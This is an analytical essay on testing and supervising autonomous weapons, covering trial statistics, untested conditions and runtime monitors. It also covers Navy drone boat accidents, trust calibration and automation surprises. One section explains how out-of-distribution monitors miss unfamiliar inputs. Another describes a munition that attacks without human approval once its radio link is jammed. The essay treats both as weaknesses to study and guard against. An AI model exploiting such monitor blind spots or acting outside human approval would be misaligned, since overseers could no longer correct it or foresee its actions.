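Most of what an army knows about a new weapon before using it in combat comes from tests. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they built the weapon as specified, from validation, which checks whether a weapon built that way does what its users need. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon under realistic conditions, ideally against a team playing the enemy. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO, operational testing is especially important because it assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications.

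An anti-tank weapon that mistakes harvesters for tanks could pass verification if its specification defines a target as any heavy vehicle with a certain engine noise and radar echo, because a harvester can fit that description. Validation would reveal the problem if the testers thought to include a harvester. An operational test on farmland at harvest time might reveal it even if nobody had anticipated the problem, which is a good reason to test in realistic surroundings.

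Machine learning makes verification harder because developers train the image recogniser on labelled images instead of writing a specification for it. Testers can try the recogniser on other images, but they have no rule to check it against.

The Department of Defense requires verification, validation and realistic operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its directive lists human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and the risk of unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number for either. Once somebody chooses a number, a short calculation shows how many trials are needed to support it.

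### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and testers run n independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

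If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers therefore need about 300 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1 per cent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would then need about 470 trials in total to support a rate below 1 per cent.

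Even a weapon that is more reliable than the testers require will often fail at least once in 3,000 trials. If its true failure rate were 0.05 per cent, half the rate that the testers wanted to rule out, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing them without a failure. Live trials on this scale are also expensive. If each one destroyed a munition worth $50,000, the munitions alone would cost $150 million.

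The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the trials are run under the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. None of these three requirements is easy to meet.

Suppose a team flies 300 trials without a failure, ten a day for 30 days. If success depends mainly on the day's weather and light, ten flights on one day provide little more evidence than one flight, and the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent trials. The team can then be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Similarly, if a software fault appears on only one day in a hundred, a team needs about 300 separate test days for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it, however many weapons it launches each day.

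A software update changes the system under test. If engineers retrain the recogniser, 3,000 trials of the old version without a failure do not bound the new version's failure rate unless someone can show that the change does not affect the behaviour tested. Before a weapon enters service, the Department of Defense requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires appropriate testing of later changes. Both requirements are sensible, but the more often engineers update a weapon, the fewer trials each version gets.

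It is also hard to sample the conditions of use, because they can combine in so many ways. If ten conditions matter, such as light, weather, terrain and traffic, and each has four levels, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At 100 trials a day, a team would need almost 29 years to try each combination once.

Testers can do better by choosing combinations of conditions carefully. Ten conditions with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 pairings. Each trial covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. These trials would expose a fault that appears whenever fog coincides with snow, but they could easily miss one that also requires a burning vehicle nearby.

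Random tests will almost certainly miss a fault that appears in only one of a million combinations of conditions, but an enemy who discovers the fault can create that combination repeatedly. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) notes that designers may randomise some of a weapon's behaviour to stop enemies from exploiting it, which also makes the weapon less predictable. The paper also argues that military reasons for automation, such as the need for speed and the loss of radio links, lead armies to use AI for complex tasks in unstructured surroundings. Testers find those conditions the hardest to sample.

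Testers may also mistake luck for reliability. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a tank crew that depends on a normally reliable surveillance feed. An enemy secretly replaces the feed with a false one showing civilians in front of the target, and by coincidence civilians really are there. If the crew holds fire, it makes the right decision by luck, but a test that scored only the outcome would count the decision as a success.

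### Missions outside the tested conditions

Suppose testers have done everything properly for the conditions they covered, but some missions will take place outside those conditions. Let b be the bound on the failure rate inside the tested conditions, and let w be the share of missions outside them. If nothing is known about how the weapon behaves there, one must allow for the possibility that it fails every time:

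- overall failure rate ≤ (1 − w) × b + w

If w is 5 per cent and b is 0.1 per cent, the overall bound is 0.095 + 5, or about 5.1 per cent. Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, the weapon could therefore fail in about one mission in 20, although someone who had seen those trials might expect at most one failure in 1,000.

This mixed bound is an upper limit, and the weapon may do much better. More trials of the same kind would hardly lower it. Three million clean trials would lower it only to 5.0 per cent, whereas reducing the untested share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it to 1.1 per cent. Testers can reduce that share by testing in more kinds of places, and commanders can do so by keeping the weapon out of places where nobody has tested it.

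The value of w is a guess about a future war. Planners may estimate it from past campaigns, but one early harvest can make the estimate wrong.

### Ways of improving the evidence

Simulation lets engineers run many more trials. A thousand computers, each running one trial a second, could test all 1,048,576 combinations in under 18 minutes. But a simulated countryside contains only what programmers put into it. If they leave out harvesters, the simulation cannot show how the weapon would respond to one, however many nights they simulate. Engineers can check the simulation against live trials, but only in the conditions where they have run live trials.

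In stress testing, testers look for failures instead of sampling typical missions. They might cover vehicles with netting, feed false signals to the sensors or ask a team of specialists to defeat the weapon. This finds faults much faster than random trials do, but it does not show how often the weapon will fail in use. Testers choose the trials for their difficulty, not for how often such conditions occur, so ten failures in 100 trials do not mean that one mission in ten will fail. Fixing the faults they find also does not show how many remain.

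A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a weapon's inputs during a mission and flags those that look unfamiliar. The weapon can then hold fire or ask an operator. In the example above, 50 of every 1,000 missions fall outside the tested conditions. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the other 950, and the weapon aborts every flagged mission. Only five unfamiliar missions then go ahead, and the overall ceiling falls from 5.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But 95 of the 140 alarms are false, and a commander who keeps losing missions to them will want the monitor made less sensitive.

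If the monitor detected only half of the unfamiliar cases in the field, because they differed from the examples used to tune it, the upper limit would be about 2.6 per cent.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025), gives a reason to expect such shortfalls. It examines two common kinds of monitor for image classifiers. The first flags an image if the classifier is uncertain about its label. On a weapon, such a monitor might flag a half-hidden tank, which is familiar but hard to classify, and pass a harvester that the classifier confidently labels a tank. The second measures how far an image lies from the training images in terms of the features the classifier has learned. But the classifier learned those features to separate the known classes, and they may leave out whatever makes a new object strange. In the paper's example,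 a classifier trained on cats and dogs confidently mislabels an aeroplane. Larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar images did not remove the basic mismatch between what the monitors measure and whether an image is unfamiliar. The work concerns image classifiers in general, so it does not show how often a monitor on a particular weapon would fail.

Simpler monitors may be more dependable. Devitt describes a drone that usually confirms a target through its own recognition software, a human operator and outside surveillance. If it loses its communication links and has only its own software, it may have to withdraw. Designers can list in advance which links should be working, so this check does not depend on recognising something new. However, an enemy can stop the drone by jamming it. Many armies want autonomy so that jamming will not stop their weapons, which gives them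 a reason to leave the check out.

After each update, engineers can retest the new version on recorded data and in simulation, and then repeat some live trials. The Department of Defense also requires a "monitoring regime" for changes in a weapon's surroundings, its data inputs and its use. Monitoring is harder when a munition destroys itself beyond radio range. The evidence of what it selected, and why, may be lost with it, so the army may never learn that the munition hit a harvester.

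### Certification in place of control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, argued that the debate focused too much on human control at the moment of attack, when people often have poor information and make mistakes under pressure. She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead, in which people would take responsibility for certifying, before a weapon was used, that rigorous tests had shown it to perform better than humans in similar circumstances.

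Her proposal has the advantage of focusing on results. A tired operator who approves every attack may protect civilians less well than a carefully tested weapon. Certification could also help meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing requirement, which is that someone understand a weapon's abilities and accept blame for its effects. A named official who signed the certificate after studying the tests might meet both parts.

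The main objection is that a certificate has the same limits as the tests behind it. Suppose human crews attack the wrong object in 1 per cent of engagements. By the rule of three, 300 trials without such an error could show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon does better, but only in the conditions tested. If 5 per cent of missions fall outside those conditions, the trials put no limit on the weapon's errors in those missions. Its overall error rate could then be above 5 per cent, so the trials no longer show that it outperforms people.

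Good certification is necessary whether or not a person approves each attack, because a commander who approves a strike still relies on sensors, maps and munitions that somebody else has tested. But it is not sufficient. According to Devitt, meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and that it suits its context. A certificate issued years earlier can provide good evidence of reliability, but somebody still has to decide whether the conditions of a particular attack are similar to those of the tests.

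Certification is most convincing when it is limited to the conditions the evidence covers. The US Department of Defense requires many autonomous weapons to pass a senior review before development and again before entering service. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. This requirement keeps the approval tied to the evidence only if someone notices the change.

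### Pressure on test time

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent check on weapon tests. For autonomous weapons, it oversees the development of standards for operational tests and evaluates whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them. It also directs data collection and the retesting of changes after the first operational tests.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the Pentagon's testing office. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress,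 reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the number before the cut at 126.

The number of weapon programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. This drop overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some programmes left the list after they finished testing, merged or ended. But the office's staff also told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in fields where they lacked expertise. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, but it did not identify a faulty weapon that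 had reached troops as a result.

The directive's testing duties apply even to weapons that the office does not oversee, but the service that wants them has more influence over how hard those tests are. Outsiders also have less chance to check the tests. By August 2026 the office had removed its annual reports from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable, because an enemy who knows where a weapon fails can exploit the fault, but secrecy also prevents the public from learning how many trials support a claim of safety.

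Policy on drones has moved in the same direction. Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* reports that in 2025 Hegseth told the services to "modify or delete" policies that overregulate testing, among other things. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones. Some of these systems are not autonomous weapons, because they are passive sensors or because a person decides when to fire. Others can select and engage drones themselves under an operator's supervision, and the directive exempts many of these from senior review, though not from testing.

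The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the announcement, which uses the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War. The main provisions that affect testing are:

- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk.
- They must use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions.
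- They must use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk.

Officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected copy of 5 November requires them to record any denial or delay as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to public safety.

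The provision on sharing test data is statistically sound if the test conditions match. If the Army and the Navy each run 150 trials of the same version in similar surroundings without a failure, together they have the 300 trials needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The ban on repeated reviews is riskier. A system cleared at a desert base may behave differently beside a busy port, where there are more birds, cranes and radio signals. An official who does not know that these affect the system may see no "material change", so the system may not be reviewed again and the difference may go unnoticed.

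It is unclear how closely anyone is checking the military services' testing. In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how the services were carrying out counter-drone guidance, including guidance on testing. In June the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) changed the objective, and the new title refers only to how well the systems work together.

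### The cost of delay

Hegseth summarised the case for speed in November 2025, when he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A weapon protects nobody while it spends another year in testing. The Department of War cites an inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed to drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Army Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, the spokesman for the counter-drone task force, who similarly argued that the task force faces a "fast-moving threat".

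Whether that argument succeeds depends partly on how likely the weapon is to have a hidden flaw. Suppose a new interceptor would save four lives a month at a base under attack, so that 12 more people would die during three more months of tests. Suppose also that the tests would find any hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would otherwise kill 50 people. If the chance of a flaw is 10 per cent, the tests save five lives on average, and the base should use the interceptor now. If the chance is 30 per cent, they save 15, and the base should wait.

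The calculation depends on the chance of a hidden flaw, which is hard to estimate for untested conditions. It also counts all deaths equally, although delay may kill soldiers at the base while a flaw may kill civilians next to it. Interim approval can ease this trade-off if it limits the interceptor to the conditions already tested. If those cover most of the expected attacks, the base gets most of the protection immediately, and testers can examine the remaining conditions over the following months.

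## Why personnel struggle to anticipate what the system will do

A commander can learn from a test report how often a weapon failed in past trials, but the crew using it needs to know what the weapon is doing now and what it will do next. Soldiers need to know the same about one another, and research on teamwork explains how they manage it.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people who coordinate must be able to predict one another's actions, redirect one another, maintain common ground (the knowledge and assumptions they share), and keep a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together and to warn the others before dropping out. The paper is about software agents in general and contains no measurements of weapons, but a weapon's crew depends on all four.

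### How a weapon can fail as a teammate

Members of skilled teams learn to predict one another through long experience together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on fixed procedures. Both methods can fail with an adaptive weapon. A drone that replans its route around smoke or jamming may fly differently on two launches that looked identical to the crew, so the crew cannot reliably predict its behaviour from past launches or fixed procedures. Klein and colleagues note the irony that making a system more adaptable may make it less predictable. Operators may also become more reluctant to adjust their own behaviour to a system that adapts to their habits.

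Even people have to work constantly to maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. A commander who sends a munition a new no-strike zone has no equivalent check, because an acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived, not that the munition's navigation places the edge of the zone where it appears on the map.

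People also guess what a teammate will do by imagining themselves in the same position. According to Klein and colleagues, this shortcut usually fails with machines. A soldier would recognise a combine harvester at a glance, and may assume without thinking that the weapon's software would too.

A munition beyond radio range cannot receive new orders. Even with a working link, an operator can only give orders that fit the software's categories. The operator may be able to exclude a map square or a type of target, but an order to "leave the farmers alone tonight" has no effect if the software lacks a category for farmers. Klein and colleagues recommend "policies", limits on a system's behaviour that people can change during operations without rewriting its code. Such limits are useful for weapons too, but people can set them well only if they know which situations the system handles competently.

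Warning others is the hardest duty to build into a machine. A driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency lights to tell other drivers not to expect normal driving. Klein and colleagues contrast this with an aircraft whose autopilot compensates for ice on a wing. The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over too late or unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. A weapon that misidentifies a harvester as a tank with high confidence may give no warning at all.

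Klein and colleagues wrote more than twenty years ago that no automation available or expected soon could enter fully into a human-style compact. Software now handles language far better, but a munition that carries only a camera, a recogniser and an autopilot still has little to report beyond its position and status.

### Automation surprises and mode confusion

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "automation surprises" for cases where automation does something its users did not expect, often while working as designed. Klein and colleagues cite classic findings that pilots of highly automated airliners sometimes wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

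Many of these surprises come from mode confusion. A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. On the Airbus A320, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, so "33" could mean a gentle slope of 3.3 degrees or a steep descent of 3,300 feet a minute. French investigators considered this kind of confusion a likely explanation for the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people.

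Users are even less likely to notice a mode change that the system makes by itself. For example, a loitering munition might need an operator's approval for each attack while its radio link holds, but attack without approval once the link has been down for 30 seconds. A crew that trains where the link never fails will think of it as a weapon with a human in the loop, even though enemy jamming can take the human out. Unless the display shows the change, the operator may keep waiting for an approval request when the weapon no longer needs approval.

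More routine use does not necessarily correct the crew's understanding of how the munition behaves. If the munition changes mode on one mission in 200, a crew that has flown 50 missions has a 78 per cent chance of never having seen it happen. Fifty missions without a mode change will have made that crew more confident in an incomplete understanding.

Instructors can rehearse the mode changes listed in the manual, but not those that nobody has identified. When harvesters appear, for example, an image recogniser's behaviour may change as sharply as if it had switched modes, although it has no "harvest" mode and no indicator shows the change.

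### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

Three incidents during U.S. Navy tests off California in 2025 show how hard it can be to determine who or what caused an unexpected event. None involved an attack on a target, so they are evidence about coordination, not target recognition.

In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that the boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, although stopping is a sensible response to a software problem for one boat in empty water. Personnel towed boats ashore through the night, finishing at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life"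 unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that Anduril attributed the towing, in what appears to be the same event, to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large integration events, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place to discover such faults. That is a fair defence of testing, but it also means that a crew may be working with equipment whose makers have not yet reconciled their assumptions.

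On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

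An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), adds that the test began with the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. L3Harris and Anduril had made autonomous operating systems for the boats. Anyone on the support boat who relied on those settings would have had no reason to expect the engine to start.

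In July one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies built the other. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both the June and July accidents. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. If so, the problem was at least partly in the connection between separate systems, which neither a hull builder nor a software company can fully check alone. But this account relies on one anonymous source, who did not specify the human error. The Navy,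 Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two other people. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the product's safety. The public evidence about the June accident is consistent with either a crew member sending a command to the wrong boat or software sending a command that nobody intended. Either way, the accident shows that a command can endanger people near an autonomous system who neither gave it nor saw it.

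### Too much trust and too little

After such incidents, a crew has to decide how far to rely on the equipment. *How much trust is enough?*, a guide on a military ethics website, uses a common definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable because one has positive expectations of another party, so trust involves accepting some uncertainty. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, Tim McFarland contrasts this with legal discussions of AI, which are usually about how people can reliably guide what a system does.

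Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the current conditions. A crew that relies on a system too much may send an anti-tank weapon over farmland at harvest time. People can also rely on a system too little. A crew that switches off a dependable interceptor after one false alarm may let a missile through, and a commander who distrusts a precise weapon may choose artillery that puts more civilians at risk.

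Personnel can know a weapon's average reliability and still rely on it too much or too little. The anti-tank weapon might identify targets correctly 99 per cent of the time in open country, where it flies 19 missions out of 20, but only 60 per cent of the time over farmland during the harvest. Its average is about 97 per cent. A crew that assumes 97 per cent everywhere will be slightly too cautious in open country and far too trusting over the farmland. If the crew then sees the weapon attack a harvester and stops using it altogether, it will also stop using it in open country, where the weapon is reliable.

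People learn from experience how much to trust a system only if they find out whether it was right. The operator of a surveillance drone can often compare its alerts with the video, but the crew of a munition that explodes while out of contact with them usually has no similar way to check for mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes such mistakes harder to notice.

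### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the problem involves more than calibration. They distinguish trust based on predictability or reliability, which suits all kinds of artefacts, from a deeper, interpersonal trust based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust.

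A soldier needs only thin trust in a rifle, because knowing what it will do in familiar conditions is enough. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battlefield conditions change quickly and training cannot cover them all. A soldier who knows why a comrade acts can form reasonable expectations of what that comrade will do in a situation neither has met before.

According to Roff and Danks, an autonomous weapon fits neither relationship. It may do new things even in familiar conditions, which undermines thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts, and the concepts they use to explain one another may not apply to it. They conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust.

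Roff and Danks's argument concerns machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal, a narrower class of weapons than the usual definition of autonomy covers. The drones that flew into Zaporizhzhia apparently followed a route and looked for listed types of object, so they may fall outside this class. Soldiers could develop thin trust in such a drone's autopilot and camera, but they would not know from this who was sheltering beside the target.

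A paper from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that people can trust AI by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. This is close to thin trust, but the paper adds that performance and reliability alone do not create such trust. Commanders and operators also need adequate training, and armed forces may need to change their organisation and culture. If the paper is right, soldiers can trust a weapon that has no values, but they still need grounds for their expectations, and past performance provides few in a novel situation.

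### Whether joint training can build trust

Roff and Danks do not think the barrier is permanent. They suggest giving the weapon a specialised handler, as armies do for animals, and training it with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. They also want a new development and acquisition process so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses. Armies may need all of these measures.

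The comparison with animals gives good reason to doubt that trust requires knowing human-style reasons. A dog's handler cannot ask it why it stopped, but after months together the handler can often tell whether the dog is confident or hesitant, and can hold it back. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, similarly expect people to get better at predicting a system's responses as they become familiar with it, and think this could improve human control over time. They offer this as a design principle, not a measured result.

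A munition that destroys itself cannot be used for further training. But unlike dogs, all copies with the same software version run the same program, so a unit's experience with one copy applies to the others. This advantage lasts only until engineers retrain the model, after which a weapon with the same name and casing behaves somewhat differently.

More seriously, training together may improve predictions only in the conditions used for training. Suppose a unit correctly predicts what its weapon will do in all 90 familiar exercises but in only five of ten unfamiliar ones. Its overall record of 95 out of 100 would look like a good basis for trust, even though its predictions in novel situations would be right only about half the time.

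Soldiers can predict a comrade's behaviour in a new place more easily than a weapon's because the comrade's reasons still apply there. A soldier who has seen a comrade hold fire because a driver was a farmer can expect the same restraint in the next valley. When a weapon does not fire on a tractor, the cause may be a cool engine or the angle of the camera, and the same software may attack the same tractor an hour later. The unit does not know enough about the cause to expect the weapon to hold fire elsewhere.

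Roff and Danks are right that experience alone cannot justify trusting a weapon under conditions that differ from those experienced. Joint training can still be useful, because a unit can learn where its experience ends and refuse to use the weapon beyond that point, even without understanding why it behaves as it does. Soldiers would trust the weapon less than they trust one another, and this approach works only if they can recognise unfamiliar conditions. They will notice a new kind of vehicle more readily than a change in engine temperature that affects only how the software responds.

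This limitation is a problem for proposals to treat autonomous weapons as subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is too restrictive an idea for increasingly autonomous systems and that armed forces should think in terms of command. It draws on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to use their initiative. Mission command requires mutual trust and shared understanding, and the paper's answer to whether machines can meet several of its principles is "Yes and No", depending on context.

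Mission command is most useful when circumstances change and the plan no longer fits, because a subordinate who understands the purpose can work out what to do. An autonomous weapon's behaviour is also hardest to foresee in those circumstances. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional but technologically feasible operation. The example makes the proposal concrete, but it cannot show that a crew would predict the system's behaviour correctly.

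### What interfaces and explanations can repair

Better displays can prevent many surprises. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning, so that users can see what automation is doing and will do next, and can redirect it easily when needed. For the loitering munition described above, the display could show a countdown from the moment the link fails, with a plain warning that the munition will attack without approval when the countdown reaches zero. On a towed drone boat, a light visible from the support boat could show whether the engine will accept commands.

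These measures have drawbacks. Klein and colleagues warn that frequent minor messages can make important ones easy to miss, and that signalling and monitoring take time and energy from everyone involved. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource, so an operator who uses it to interpret a display has less left for deciding whether to attack.

Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it arises. Prior control allows more time to think, but with less accurate information about the situation. If a munition will lose contact after launch, the commander needs any explanation of its behaviour beforehand. For example, software could mark the objects in that afternoon's surveillance footage that the munition would attack. If it marked a harvester, the commander would see the mistake in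 time, but a harvester that arrived after dark would not appear in the footage.

An explanation can also reveal a flaw before it causes a mistake. For an experiment in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they were shown which parts of each image had led to the label, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

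The highlights showed that the classifier relied on snow even in pictures it had labelled correctly, which a count of errors could not have shown. But the participants were few, understood machine learning and were not under fire. The flaw was also easy to interpret once they saw it. A highlight over a tank's hot engine would show a crew which cue the recogniser uses, but someone would still have to realise that a harvester's engine is hot too, so the recogniser might mistake one for a tank.

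Success in a military exercise is not direct evidence that soldiers can anticipate what a system will do. Chomsky reports a claim by Anduril, which makes the Ghost-X uncrewed helicopter, that a U.S. Army brigade using the aircraft performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. The figure measures the brigade's performance, not how well its soldiers foresaw the aircraft's behaviour.

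In a more direct experiment, researchers would pause recorded missions just before the system acts and ask soldiers to predict what happens next. Only one of two groups would have the new display, and the scenes would include conditions that neither group had trained for. If the display improved predictions only in familiar scenes, it would make routine operations smoother but would not give the crew more control in new situations.

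## Why a supervisor often cannot step in effectively

A crew that cannot foresee what a weapon will do may still hope to stop it when it goes wrong. To do so, a supervisor must notice the fault, judge correctly what to do about it, and act in time. If N, J and A stand for these three events, then:

- P(successful intervention) = P(N) × P(J | N) × P(A | N and J)

P(J | N) is the probability that the supervisor judges correctly after noticing the fault, and the last term is the probability of acting in time after noticing the fault and judging correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that the three values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so the supervisor would stop only about one mistake in five, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

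Fixing one step is not enough. Unlimited time to act would raise the last value to 1, but the product only to 0.42. For a 90 per cent chance of overall success, each step would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The steps also share the same limited time, so a supervisor who takes ten seconds longer to notice a fault has ten seconds less to judge it and respond.

### Noticing the fault

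Supervisors of reliable equipment spend most of their time watching for faults that rarely occur, and people do this badly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing more of the jumps than at the start.

A supervisor can also look at the right screen and misunderstand it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator watching video from an anti-tank weapon might perceive a large, hot vehicle without understanding that it is a combine harvester. Another might recognise the harvester but not realise that the weapon is about to attack it.

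In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people shifting from working on the task to passively receiving the program's output. The loss also depended on how much of the task a person kept, which suggests designers can reduce it by leaving people some of the work.

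Even an alert supervisor can notice only what the display shows. If the software replaces the video with an icon labelled "tank", a harvester misidentified as a tank looks the same on the screen as a real one.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why better automation can leave a less capable person in charge of emergencies. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. They also ask people to check that the machine is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than people.

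Operators' skills decline without use. Someone who used to identify aircraft or vehicles every day may be out of practice after a few years of monitoring. The machine hands over control when conditions are abnormal, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

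A more reliable weapon can be much safer in familiar conditions even if its crew is less practised at catching mistakes. Suppose an older weapon picks the wrong target ten times in 1,000 and its well-practised crew catches half of these mistakes, so five get through. A newer weapon picks the wrong target once in 1,000, but its crew is out of practice and catches only 10 per cent of mistakes, so on average 0.9 get through. Now suppose that in a novel situation, such as the night of the unexpected harvest, either weapon would pick the wrong target 400 times in 1,000. The practised crew would let 200 mistakes through and the unpractised crew 360. The newer weapon's good record would not have shown how little protection its crew provides in such a situation.

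### Judging whether the machine is wrong

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice from a machine. Air defence crews have made both kinds of mistake, with Patriot missile batteries and on the cruiser USS Vincennes.

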